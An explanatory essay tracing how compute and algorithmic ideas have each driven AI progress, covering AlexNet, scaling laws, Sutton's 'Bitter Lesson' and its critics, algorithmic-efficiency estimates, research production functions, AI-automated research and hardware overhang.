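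An article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation estimates that AlexNet did about 1,600 times as many multiplications as LeNet, the AT&T group's network. That is nearly eleven doublings in 14 years. Moore's law, usually stated as a doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years, gives seven doublings over that period, or a factor of 128. Graphics processors helped make up the difference. Their many small processors suit a neural network far better than the Connection Machine's had suited Moravec's robot program.

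The data were equally new. A network with tens of millions of weights can memorise a small collection of pictures without learning anything that applies to others. Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues had built ImageNet by paying people over the internet to label photographs. The Toronto group also used several recent techniques. It replaced units' negative totals with zero, which made training several times faster, and switched off randomly chosen units during training so that the network could not rely too heavily on any one of them. But convolution, gradient descent and backpropagation were all more than twenty years old.

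Larger networks, more data and faster computers were useful mainly in combination, so the credit can't be divided as it can in chess, by running the old program on the new machine. A network the size of LeNet would have been too small to benefit much from ImageNet, and AlexNet would have taken years to train on a 1998 computer. Asked in Aventine's *The Likelihood and Risks of Superintelligent Machines* whether hardware or ideas had mattered more, Russell said "a bit of both" and compared them to the chicken and the egg. Once companies saw in 2010–2012 that large convolutional networks gave much better results but took weeks to train, they invested in hardware to speed up the training.

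Russell was more doubtful about what the networks had learned. By the time of the interview, he said, programs routinely reached 98 percent accuracy on ImageNet, while people who had spent weeks studying the categories reached about 95 percent. But researchers at MIT found that in many cases a program did just as well when given only a few pixels from the border of the picture, with none of the object visible, because it had learned which backgrounds usually go with which objects. Anyone who used the scores to measure progress toward general vision would have overestimated that progress, much as Dreyfus had warned.

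AlexNet is a counterexample to Allen and Greaves's premise, though only for a narrow task. The Toronto group did not need a theory of human vision to write a program that recognised dogs. No one yet knew whether the same could be done for everything people do.

### Scaling laws

In 2012 nobody could predict how much better a bigger network would perform. By 2020 researchers at OpenAI could do so for language models, at least as measured by loss, the model's error in predicting text. Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters (mostly weights) to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text. The loss depended strongly on the number of parameters, the amount of text and the compute, but only weakly on the shape of the network. A model with 6 very wide layers had a loss within 3 percent of that of a model with 48 narrower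 layers.

For a model with $N$ parameters and as much text as it can use, they fitted

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8 \times 10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}.$$

The parameter count leaves out parameters that only convert tokens and their positions into numbers. The formula gives a loss of 2.30 for the largest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. A model ten times as large should have a loss of 1.93.

The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each correct token. A loss of 2.30 therefore means that the model gives the correct token a probability of 10 percent, as a geometric average, and a loss of 1.93 means 14.5 percent. The tenfold larger model is noticeably better at predicting the next token, but it is still usually unsure. According to the same study, it also needs about 5.5 times as much text to avoid a penalty for having too little.

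The formula allowed laboratories to justify large purchases of hardware. A laboratory could train a series of small models, check that their losses lay on the expected curve and estimate how a much more expensive model would perform. The builders of expert systems and the Fifth Generation engineers had no comparable method. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the curve flattening at the upper end of their range, but noted that it must eventually flatten because the loss cannot reach zero.

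They gave less reliable advice on how to use the compute, recommending that most of it go into larger models and that training stop early. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate. The two recommendations already differ widely for a hundredfold increase in compute.

| Recommendation for 100 times the compute | Increase in model size | Increase in training text |
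|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | About 29 times | About 3.5 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | About 10 times | About 10 times |

Hoffmann's group attributed part of the difference to how the earlier experiments set the step size. Training usually begins with large steps and ends with small ones. Kaplan and colleagues used schedules designed for long runs and estimated the results of shorter runs from midway through the long ones, before the steps became small. These estimates made training on less text look worse than it was.

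The corrected formula also has a term for the minimum loss, which the earlier one left out:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Here $D$ is the number of training tokens, and the researchers estimated the other constants from experiments, putting $E$ at 1.69. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. By their fit, its limited size added about 0.05 to its loss and its limited text added about 0.25, so it was too large for the amount of text it was trained on. Hoffmann and colleagues then used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model with a quarter as many parameters, on more than four times as much text. It did better than Gopher on most tests.

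Chinchilla is a good example of progress without faster hardware. But it took hundreds of training runs to discover that Gopher had too many parameters and too little training data for its compute budget, and a laboratory with little compute could not have done those runs.

Scaling laws predict a language model's average error on text, which people rarely care about directly. They want to know whether the model can do arithmetic or write a working program, and the formulas contain no term for either ability. A small improvement in the average can come from slightly better guesses everywhere or from a large improvement on a few rare kinds of text.

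A test may show a sudden jump even when the ability it measures improves smoothly. Suppose a task requires twenty correct tokens in a row. A model that gets each one right 80 percent of the time will complete the task about 1 percent of the time. At 95 percent per token, it succeeds 36 percent of the time, and at 99 percent, 82 percent. Researchers who saw only the final scores might think the ability had appeared suddenly. A laboratory in 2020 could therefore use a scaling law to predict that its next model would be better, but not what the model would be able to do, let alone whether language models lead to general intelligence.

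### Does doubling the speed add only one bit?

Mind Matters' *Moore or Less* argues that faster computers hardly help any AI method that relies on search, including the training of deep networks. Suppose a computer takes a year to search every combination of 100,000 bits. A computer twice as fast can search 100,001 bits in the same time, because it can go through all the old combinations once with the new bit set to 0 and once with it set to 1. After forty doublings, the computer is a trillion times faster and can search 100,040 bits in a year.

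The arithmetic is correct for exhaustive search, and Garey and Johnson had made the same point about exponential methods in general. But the example of 100,000 bits is misleading. The number of possible combinations of 100,000 bits has 30,103 digits, while a machine that checks a billion billion combinations a second can check every combination of only 84 bits in a year.

Gradient descent trains a deep network without an exhaustive search. The largest model that Kaplan and colleagues trained had 1.5 billion parameters, which is 24 billion bits if each parameter is stored in 16 bits. An exhaustive search could never have tried every combination of that many bits. Gradient descent avoids trying the vast majority of them because each step uses the slope of the loss to change all the parameters at once.

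Doubling the speed therefore has a very different effect. A computer twice as fast can train a model with twice as many parameters on the same text in the same time, which adds 24 billion bits. If the laboratory follows Hoffmann's advice and increases parameters and text by the same factor, the gain is about 10 billion bits.

The objection is partly right about diminishing returns. Under the formula for compute that Kaplan and colleagues fitted, doubling the compute reduces the loss by only about 3.4 percent. But laboratories can obtain this small gain repeatedly, and it doesn't depend on the model being small to start with.

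The objection also holds for learning problems that offer no useful slope. In one such problem, a program sees rows of lit and unlit points, each labelled by whether an odd number of certain points are lit, and must learn which points count. Until it has found nearly all of them, its guesses are no better than chance, and almost no small change improves them. A network with several layers can represent the answer, which a perceptron with small detectors could not, but the work gradient descent needs to find it may grow exponentially with the number of points. Friedberg met the same difficulty in 1957 when he changed programs at random. The success of gradient descent on pictures and text shows that those subjects have slopes to follow, which nobody had proved in advance.

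### "The Bitter Lesson" and its critics

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which a program learns from rewards), drew on this history in *The Bitter Lesson* (March 2019) to argue that the methods that make the best use of growing computing power have won in the long run, "and by a large margin". He named two kinds of such methods, search and learning.

He explains this by the length of research projects. Over a few years the available computing power changes little, so the easiest way to improve a program is to add human knowledge about the task, which brings quick and satisfying gains. Over a longer period, computing gets so much cheaper that a simpler method overtakes the program, and the added knowledge may have made the program too complicated to benefit from the new machines. Time spent on one approach is not available for the other, although a researcher could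 in principle pursue both.

Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech and vision. In a speech recognition competition run by an American defence agency in the 1970s, programs that used statistical models and did more computing beat programs built on knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. In vision, researchers first wrote programs that looked for edges and simple solid shapes, then dropped all of these methods when deep networks performed better. Sutton recommended that researchers stop building in their own ideas about space, objects or other minds, and build in only methods that let a program discover these for itself.

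The chess example is less clear than he suggests. Deep Blue relied on massive search, but its engineers spent most of their time before the rematch on its chess knowledge. AlphaZero fits his argument much better, since it learned without human games.

A more serious difficulty is that some general methods used a lot of computation and still failed, such as resolution and Friedberg's learning machine. Sutton can reply that he means only methods that "continue to scale", but then the lesson risks being circular, because those are by definition the methods that benefit most from more compute. The lesson becomes useful if researchers can recognise such methods early. Scaling laws partly allow this, because a laboratory can measure how quickly the loss falls in small experiments before it pays for a large one.

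Cyc, with its millions of hand-written facts, is the best example in Sutton's favour that he doesn't mention.

Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (Brooks, 2019). He pointed out that the most celebrated success of deep learning, image labelling, used networks with convolutional layers that people had designed. Those layers build in the knowledge that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. He thought a network that had to learn this from examples would need many orders of magnitude more computation. People also chose the structure of each network, planned its training and labelled the data. In his view, deep learning had only moved the human work elsewhere.

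In one of Brooks's examples, a network built for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a speed limit sign. He wrote that no person would make that mistake, because people know that stop signs are red and recognise a colour even when the light changes. The network had not learned to do this from tens of millions of training pictures.

Later work on image recognition supports both Sutton and Brooks. In 2020 researchers at Google trained transformers, the networks used for language, to recognise images without convolutional layers. The transformers did worse than convolutional networks when trained on about a million images, but better when trained on some 300 million. Built-in knowledge helped when data and compute were scarce and became a handicap when they were plentiful, as Sutton would expect. But gathering 300 million images costs money, and Brooks's main point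 was that any comparison should count the total cost. A reader who commented on his essay suggested, as a compromise, building in knowledge that rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones, but admitted that it is not obvious how to do this.

Brooks also thought the approach was becoming unaffordable. He reported that, according to some computer architects, the doubling time for computation on a single chip was lengthening from one year to twenty, and that only very large companies could afford some training runs. A self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. He was right that universities would be unable to afford the largest experiments, but wrong to expect those experiments to stop, because the companies kept paying for them.

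Russell took a position between the two in his book *Human Compatible*, also published in 2019. He wrote that "speed alone won't give us AI", in a passage quoted by The Next Web's *Human Compatible* (2020). He thought software was holding the field back, and that even a computer as big as the universe would not help until researchers worked out how to program it. He said that "the faster the machine, the faster you get the wrong answer" in the later interview with Aventine.

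Faster hardware does not change what an existing program can do. SHRDLU on a faster machine gives the same replies sooner. In training, however, the same procedure with more compute produces a different model, usually one that makes fewer errors. Russell knew this, but claimed that the improvements would not add up to general intelligence. He thought that would take perhaps half a dozen major new ideas, or ten, but not a hundred. One was a way for a program to discover useful actions for itself, as when a robot finds out that standing up is worth doing because it makes many other things possible.

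Russell also wrote in his book that the main effect of faster machines has been to shorten experiments, "so that research can progress more quickly". He therefore accepted the weak form of the hardware claim but rejected the conclusion that speed does little for research.

In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that hardware also influences which ideas look good. She used the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea succeeds because it suits the available computers and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. While ordinary processors were improving quickly, few people had a reason to build special ones, as the makers of the Connection Machine discovered. Ideas that needed many processors working together had to wait until such hardware was available. Graphics processors, which suited neural networks, were available only because people had bought them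 to play video games. Transformers had an advantage over the older LSTMs partly because they can process all the words of a training text at once, which makes fuller use of a graphics processor, while an LSTM has to process them in order.

If Hooker is right, a method that fails on the machines of its time may still be a good one, and deep learning's success does not prove it was the best available idea. That would weaken both Dreyfus's and Sutton's readings of history. But it is hard to identify the good methods that lost out, because showing that one would have done as well as neural networks would require building hardware for it and spending years improving the method.

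### A forecast that compute would run out

Sutton's lesson depends on computing power continuing to grow. In 2022 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, predicted that the growth in compute for training could not last much longer. One of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much compute as the 2012 network that made deep learning popular, which is a doubling every five months. If chips had doubled in speed every two years, they would have supplied a factor of only 16. The remaining factor of about 37,500 came from spending on specialised chips, larger numbers of them and longer training runs.

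CSET gave three reasons to expect a slowdown. Training was expensive, the supply of AI chips was limited, and very large models caused data congestion between processors that was difficult to manage. Experts disagreed about which mattered most, but CSET thought that almost certainly nobody could overcome all three well enough to keep up the previous decade's pace. It said the slowdown might already have begun. It expected better algorithms and hardware to make up for only part of the loss, and researchers to turn to more specialised programs such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which had made great progress without record amounts of compute.

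Growth in training compute slowed only slightly. Companies now seldom publish the figures, so the comparison relies on outside estimates. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, used about 65 times the training compute of GPT-3, the company's largest model of 2020. The earlier trend would have given nearly 100 times. For xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, Epoch's estimate is roughly 1,600 times GPT-3, compared with about 4,800 on the earlier trend. By these estimates, the doubling time lengthened from five months to a little under six.

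Spending on training also rose. Outsiders estimated the cost of training GPT-3 at a few million dollars. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. CSET was right that training on this scale would be expensive, but underestimated how much investors would pay once language models had customers.

CSET advised governments to focus less on outbidding rivals for computing power and more on training and keeping talented researchers. It also warned that if only a few research centres could afford the largest models, the field would have fewer researchers and less competition. This warning didn't depend on the forecast of a slowdown, and it became more relevant when the slowdown turned out to be small.

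## 2013–2026: measuring what hardware and algorithms each contributed

After 2012, laboratories trained neural networks with more compute every year while also changing their methods. Researchers have since tried to measure how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from better methods. They have also tried to measure whether more compute helps a laboratory find better methods sooner, which matters more to the claim that faster hardware advances AI research but is much harder to measure.

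### Training to a fixed standard

A trained network gives the same answers on a faster chip, so researchers can't measure hardware's contribution by rerunning old programs on new machines, as they do in chess. Instead, they choose a standard of performance and count the operations needed to train a network that meets it. The count doesn't depend on the chip's speed, so if it falls from one year to the next, methods have improved.

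Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much compute later networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, whose five best guesses included the right label for 79.1 percent of ImageNet photographs. They trained the later networks from public code. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, with 22 times fewer passes through the photographs and half as many operations per pass. The compute needed had therefore halved about every 16 months over seven years. Chips improving at the rate of Moore's law would have become 11 times as efficient in that time.

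Better methods thus contributed more than faster chips, but bigger budgets contributed more than either. The largest training run of 2018 used about 300,000 times as much compute as the largest of 2012. Hernandez and Brown estimated that effective compute, which also counts better methods, grew 7.5 million times, which implies a factor of 25 from methods. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts equally, methods contributed about a fifth of that growth.

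The figure of 44 depends on some arbitrary choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if its designers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30. Hernandez and Brown also changed how the later networks reduced their step size during training, which often raised the measured gain two- to fourfold. More fundamentally, the method only measures how much less computation it takes to reproduce an old result. It can't measure progress when a program does something no earlier program could do with any amount of computation, and Hernandez and Brown thought such new abilities were probably the larger part of progress.

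*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes a neater comparison from satisfiability solving, an older field. In 2020, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran programs from 2019 on computers from 1999, and programs from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. Both combinations solved about the same number of problems, so twenty years of better programming had helped about as much as twenty years of better machines.

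For language models, Ho and his colleagues used statistics. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 that people had tested on the same standard collections of text. They then took the scaling law that Hoffmann's group had fitted and assumed that better methods make every parameter and every token of training text count for more each year. A model from year $Y$ with $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens performs like an older model with

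$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{a(Y-Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{b(Y-Y_0)},$$

where $Y_0$ is a reference year and the data determine $a$ and $b$. Training compute is proportional to $N$ times $D$, so the two rates add up. If the value of a parameter and the value of a token each doubled every 16 months, effective compute would double every 8.

Their estimate was also about eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Methods had again improved much faster than chips, but growth in compute still contributed more to the overall improvement.

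This approach has trouble separating the contributions of hardware and algorithms, because the newest models are usually also the largest. The researchers tried about 90 versions of their formula. Some let the scaling exponents change over time, so that a new method might help large models more than small ones. These fitted the data almost as well as the version they chose.

### From text prediction to benchmarks

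It is hard to tell what a model can do from its error in predicting text, so researchers also use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions. But models soon get nearly every question on a benchmark right, and it stops being informative. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale that places each model by its capability and each benchmark by its difficulty. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it, and the expected score rises toward 100 percent as capability increases. Researchers can therefore compare models that never took the same test.

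To convert a gain in capability into compute, the researchers needed to know how much capability a laboratory gets from extra compute when it leaves its methods alone. They estimated this from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each of which came in four sizes. On average, capability rose by 0.168 when compute increased by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7. Among the leading models, capability also rose by 0.297 a year more than extra compute could explain. Getting the same rise from compute alone would have taken

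$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

times as much of it each year. By this estimate, the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, twice as fast as the earlier study of text prediction suggested.

The estimate is very sensitive to the figure of 0.168. The first generation of Llama gives a fall of about fivefold a year, the second about fourfold, and Llama 3.1 twentyfold. Extra compute seems to have improved the Llama 3.1 models less, so the calculation attributes more of the industry's progress to methods. The researchers couldn't explain the difference and trusted the Llama 3.1 result least. Their full range runs from 1, which would mean no progress in methods, to 50. The central estimate is weak evidence because it depends on twelve models from one company.

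### Gains that grow with scale

These calculations assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained small transformers, swapped one modern component at a time for an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the modern components gave less than a twofold saving. A transformer with all of them was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, compared with the 21.7 times expected from multiplying the separate savings.

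Some improvements were hard to test this way, such as better training data and networks that use only part of their parameters for each token. Including estimates for these from other studies brought the total gain to about 76-fold, but Ho's 2024 study implied a gain of about 22,000-fold in roughly a decade.

The missing gains seem to appear only in large models. When Gundlach and his colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They estimate that the gap was 77-fold for training runs of the size common in 2017. At the scale of 2023, they estimate that replacing LSTMs with early transformers increased efficiency 352-fold, and that balancing model size and training text as Hoffmann's group recommended increased it another 3.7-fold. Changes whose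 benefit does not depend on scale added a further 2.6-fold. The total is about 3,360-fold, including an allowance for networks that use only some of their parameters at a time. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of it comes from the transformer and the better balance of size and text.

This is a long extrapolation. Their largest transformer had 29 million parameters, while the 2023 training runs they considered used about $10^{22}$ operations. Few people have studied how to train large LSTMs well, so a better-tuned LSTM might close part of the gap. But when the researchers made the difference in scaling exponents 25 percent larger or smaller, the same two changes still accounted for most of the gain.

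If they are right, nobody can divide the credit cleanly between hardware and ideas. Suppose that on a laboratory's existing machine, a new method performs as well as the old one would with 10 times the compute, and that this advantage doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. If the laboratory then buys 1,000 times as much compute, the advantage grows to 80 times. The table gives the effective compute in each case.

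| | Original compute | 1,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 1 | 1,000 |
| New method | 10 | 80,000 |

If the new method came first, it contributed a factor of 10 and the hardware a factor of 8,000. If the hardware came first, it contributed a factor of 1,000 and the method a factor of 80. On a logarithmic scale, the method's share is 20 percent in the first case and 39 percent in the second. The extra factor of 8 requires both the method and the machines, so no single percentage is right, as with chess programs.

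The same example shows how researchers can measure rapid algorithmic progress when nobody has a new idea. If a laboratory already uses the new method and only adds hardware, its lead over the old method grows from tenfold to eightyfold. Gundlach and his colleagues found this effect in their own figures. One transformer design gains about 63 percent a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs, only because companies build larger models. The same design is always about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so its annual gain over them is zero.

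| Estimate | Standard of performance | Yearly improvement in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition at AlexNet's level | 1.7-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Predicting text | About 2.8-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Scores on 38 benchmarks | About 6-fold (range 1 to 50) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, large models | Predicting text | 2.1-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | Predicting text | Less than 1.5-fold |

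The estimates also differ in what they count as a method. Studies of text prediction leave out improvements that laboratories make to a model afterwards, such as training it to reason at length before it answers. Gundlach's team cites an estimate that reasoning alone improved models as much as using about ten times the training compute, although it also makes them more expensive to run. Benchmark scores include such gains, which is one reason to expect higher estimates from studies that use benchmarks.

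For small models, algorithms may have improved more slowly than chips. Gundlach and his colleagues think that for training runs of $10^{16}$ operations, algorithms may have improved only 20-fold, compared with 32-fold for ten years of Moore's law. A university group with a few chips would have seen little of the progress that leading laboratories measured. It might also have had trouble recognising the transformer's value. Josephson described this difficulty for improvements that help only at scale.

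Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give an extreme version of this dependence. Let $A$ be the quality of the algorithms, $T$ the training compute and $C$ the capability of the resulting model, with

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T.$$

With 100 units of compute, a laboratory that improves its algorithms from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but further improvements add nothing. If it then doubles its compute and its algorithms are already at 200, capability rises to 40,000. Someone might credit half of that rise to algorithmic improvements that had added nothing until the compute doubled. Real training is less extreme, but if it resembled this example, researchers who stopped buying hardware would soon run out of useful algorithmic improvements to make.

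Gundlach's results are also evidence that ideas matter. If companies had used their 2023 compute on LSTMs, it would have been thousands of times less effective, and no faster chip was available to make up the difference.

### A production function for research

None of this shows whether more compute helps researchers find better methods in the first place. That takes a production function for discoveries, which Hanson asked Moravec for in 1998. A simple one is

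$$\text{output} = \frac{1}{0.5/K + 0.5/L},$$

where $K$ is the compute for experiments and $L$ is research effort. Imagine that each discovery takes half a month of waiting for experiments and half a month of thinking. With $K$ and $L$ both equal to 1, the laboratory makes one discovery a month. If it doubles its compute, the waiting falls to a quarter of a month, each discovery takes three-quarters of a month, and output rises by a third. With unlimited compute the waiting disappears, but the thinking still takes half a month, so output only doubles. The same limit applies to a laboratory that hires unlimited researchers and buys no compute.

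Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input replaces another. If researchers become 1 percent more expensive relative to compute, the elasticity is the percentage by which a laboratory minimizing its costs will increase its compute per researcher. In the example it is 0.5. When the elasticity is below 1, the scarcer input limits what the other can achieve, but when it is above 1, a laboratory can make up for a shortage of either input with enough of the other. The table shows how much more research a laboratory would do with extra compute and the same researchers, if the two inputs start out equally important.

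| Elasticity of substitution | Twice the compute | 100 times the compute | Unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| 0.5 | 1.33 times | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 1.41 times | 10 times | No limit |
| 2 | 1.46 times | 30 times | No limit |

The strong form of the hardware claim is correct in the top row and badly wrong in the bottom one. But the last three rows are nearly the same for a laboratory that only doubles its compute, so even a manager who knew exactly how much research had sped up would struggle to tell an elasticity of 0.5 from one of 2.

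Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent on each. Their 27 observations each covered one laboratory in one year between 2014 and 2024. Over that time compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and laboratories bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose. If compute were a poor substitute for researchers, its share should have fallen along with its price. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, well above 1.

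Whitfill and Wu then considered that researchers may need experiments close in size to the laboratory's best models. Those models grew so quickly that such an experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher, even though each operation got cheaper. Laboratories still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that they couldn't do without them. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same spending data therefore support both the view that researchers and compute replace each other easily and the view that adding one is no use without adding the other.

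Which version is right matters most to people who expect AI systems to take over AI research. If thinking can replace experiments, millions of artificial researchers could improve algorithms very quickly on existing hardware. If it can't, they would spend most of their time waiting for results. In that case, under Whitfill and Wu's model, runaway progress would be possible only if each discovery made the next one easier by a wide enough margin, which they find fairly implausible.

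The data are too weak to decide. Nobody outside the laboratories knew how much compute went to research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that each laboratory always used a third as much for research as for training its models, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. A different constant ratio would not change their estimates, but if the ratio rose or fell over the years, both could be wrong. The estimate based on large experiments could be badly wrong, because the assumption holds the number of such experiments fixed. They also had to estimate many of the salaries, and their staff counts don't separate researchers from other staff.

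Even with better records, it would be hard to separate the effects of compute and staff, because history contains few examples of one growing without the other. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected, staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year, while the world's stock of AI chips grew a little over threefold. Cunningham's team suggests giving research groups randomly chosen amounts of compute and staff, or at least asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the compute, twice the researchers, or both. Judging by the table, it would be more useful to ask about ten or a hundred times the compute. The question is open enough that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, an economic model of AI research from October 2026, leaves out compute for experiments, while accepting that it could hold progress back.

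### What laboratories spend on experiments

Laboratories' spending suggests that they value experiments highly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about $5 billion worth of compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to trial runs at different scales, generating artificial training data, basic research and other development work. Epoch AI says other laboratories follow the same pattern. It based its estimates on press reports about OpenAI's finances, which it calls "quite uncertain".

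If Epoch is roughly right, most of the cost of a famous model goes to finding out how to train it. A competitor who learned what had worked could skip most of the experiments and repeat the result for much less. Companies' spending on compute therefore produces ideas as well as bigger models, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the field lacks ideas and that hardware can't supply them.

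Spending shares also give a rough measure of what a little more compute would add. If a laboratory divides its budget as well as it can, buying 1 percent more of an input that takes 60 percent of the research budget should raise research output by about 0.6 percent. Otherwise the laboratory could do better by moving money between inputs. This rule can't be used to predict the effect of a hundred times the compute, and it depends on managers being right about what experiments are worth, when they may just be copying one another.

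Cunningham and his colleagues use the same rule to estimate the growth of total research effort. Staff and compute for experiments each grew about threefold a year, so total effort did too. Over the period with the best data, algorithms also became about three times as efficient each year. Laboratories therefore had to triple their effort every year to keep progress at a constant pace. If the pattern holds, progress in algorithms will slow when the growth of staff and hardware slows, even if researchers have not run out of ideas.

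### AI systems that do research

In the production function, compute is used to run experiments and people do the thinking. Coding agents (language models that write and run programs by themselves) have begun to use compute for some of the thinking too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models inside the company had grown 100-fold in six months.

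This could remove the limit in the worked example. If AI systems could do everything researchers do, a laboratory would only need to divide its compute between experiments and artificial researchers. Doubling the compute would double both inputs and therefore output, so more hardware could relieve a shortage of ideas. If the systems can write programs but can't judge which experiments are worth running, scarce human judgment would still limit output, although the limit may be higher than before.

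Anthropic's measurements point toward greater automation. Cunningham and colleagues report three of them.

- Researchers at the company estimated in a survey that its Claude models made them about four times as productive.
- Between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the amount of code that each engineer added to the company's programs in a day rose about eightfold.
- When Anthropic compared research decisions made by its models with those made by people, the Claude models released in 2025 did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time in April 2026.

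These figures, like OpenAI's, are all self-reported, and both companies sell the models they were measuring. People are also poor judges of their own productivity. Cunningham's team thinks the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and cites a controlled study from 2025 in which AI tools made experienced programmers slower. More code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries, and OpenAI's figure measures how much compute the company used, not the results.

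Even taken at face value, the survey doesn't suggest that AI research can yet speed itself up without more people or hardware. Cunningham and colleagues measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, an updated version of the scale that Ho's group built from benchmarks. Leading models gain about 6.5 points when compute increases by a factor of $e$. If better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, making them 1 percent more efficient adds about 0.065 points. Since research effort has to grow as fast as efficiency to keep up the pace, those 0.065 points would have to raise research effort by at least 1 percent. That requires

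$$\frac{1\%}{0.065} \approx 15\%$$

more research effort for each point on the index.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. If engineers' productivity has quadrupled since then, it has grown by about 9 percent per point. For it to have grown by 15 percent per point, it would have had to increase more than ninefold.

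The gap is too small to be reassuring for long, because each point of improvement seems to bring a larger gain than before. A ten-point improvement still left an early language model useless to researchers, but today it might automate much of a programmer's job. But speeding up engineers doesn't speed up the experiments, so research as a whole speeds up less than they do. The calculation also treats a better algorithm as equivalent to more compute at every scale, which Gundlach's experiments contradict.

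### Hardware overhang

If ideas are the bottleneck, buying more hardware may do little for years and then suddenly matter a great deal. Companies would keep building data centres that their programs used poorly. Once somebody found the missing idea, they could apply it to all those machines at once. People who study AI risk call this unused potential a hardware overhang. If Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power is right, an overhang has existed for years.

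The jump could be abrupt because replacing a program is much quicker than replacing a data centre. Suppose the first program that can do a researcher's job needs a tenth of the world's computing power. Only ten copies could run at first. If the idea behind it had come years later, when the world had 10,000 times as much computing power, 100,000 copies could have been running within weeks. The difference would be larger still if the idea's benefits increased with scale.

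Some people concerned about the dangers of AI took this as a reason to develop it quickly. They argued that if developers always use most of the available hardware to run the most capable systems, no large stock of spare machines can build up, and society gets time to adapt to each improvement. Sam Altman of OpenAI made this argument in 2023.

The If Anyone Builds It page *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* opposes hurrying and objects that training an AI system may take far more computing power than running it. A company might then use every machine it has for training and still have far more than it needs to run the system once training ends.

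The operation counts for language models show how large the surplus could be. Training on a token takes about three times as many operations as producing one. If a company trains a model on 10 trillion tokens in 100 days, the same machines could produce 30 trillion tokens in the next 100 days, or about 3.5 million a second. That is enough to run roughly 350,000 copies of the model at ten tokens a second each. The real number would be lower, because chips are less efficient at producing text than at training, but still far more than a handful.

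Someone who favours hurrying can reply that frequent releases would make each new model only slightly better than the last, so even 350,000 copies of one would not come as a shock. This assumes that small improvements have small effects, which would be wrong if one of them made the difference between a model that assists researchers and one that can replace them.

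## 2021–2026: the dispute over scaling language models

Critics now argue that language models are a dead end, as Dreyfus argued about the programs of the 1960s. They deny that larger models of the same kind will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), though they agree that the models are useful. Several of these critics build neural networks themselves.

The companies that sell the models expect far more. Fortune (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said at Davos in January 2026 that AI models would replace the work of all software developers within a year and do "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that AI is already starting to move past human level toward "superintelligence".

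### Mitchell's four fallacies

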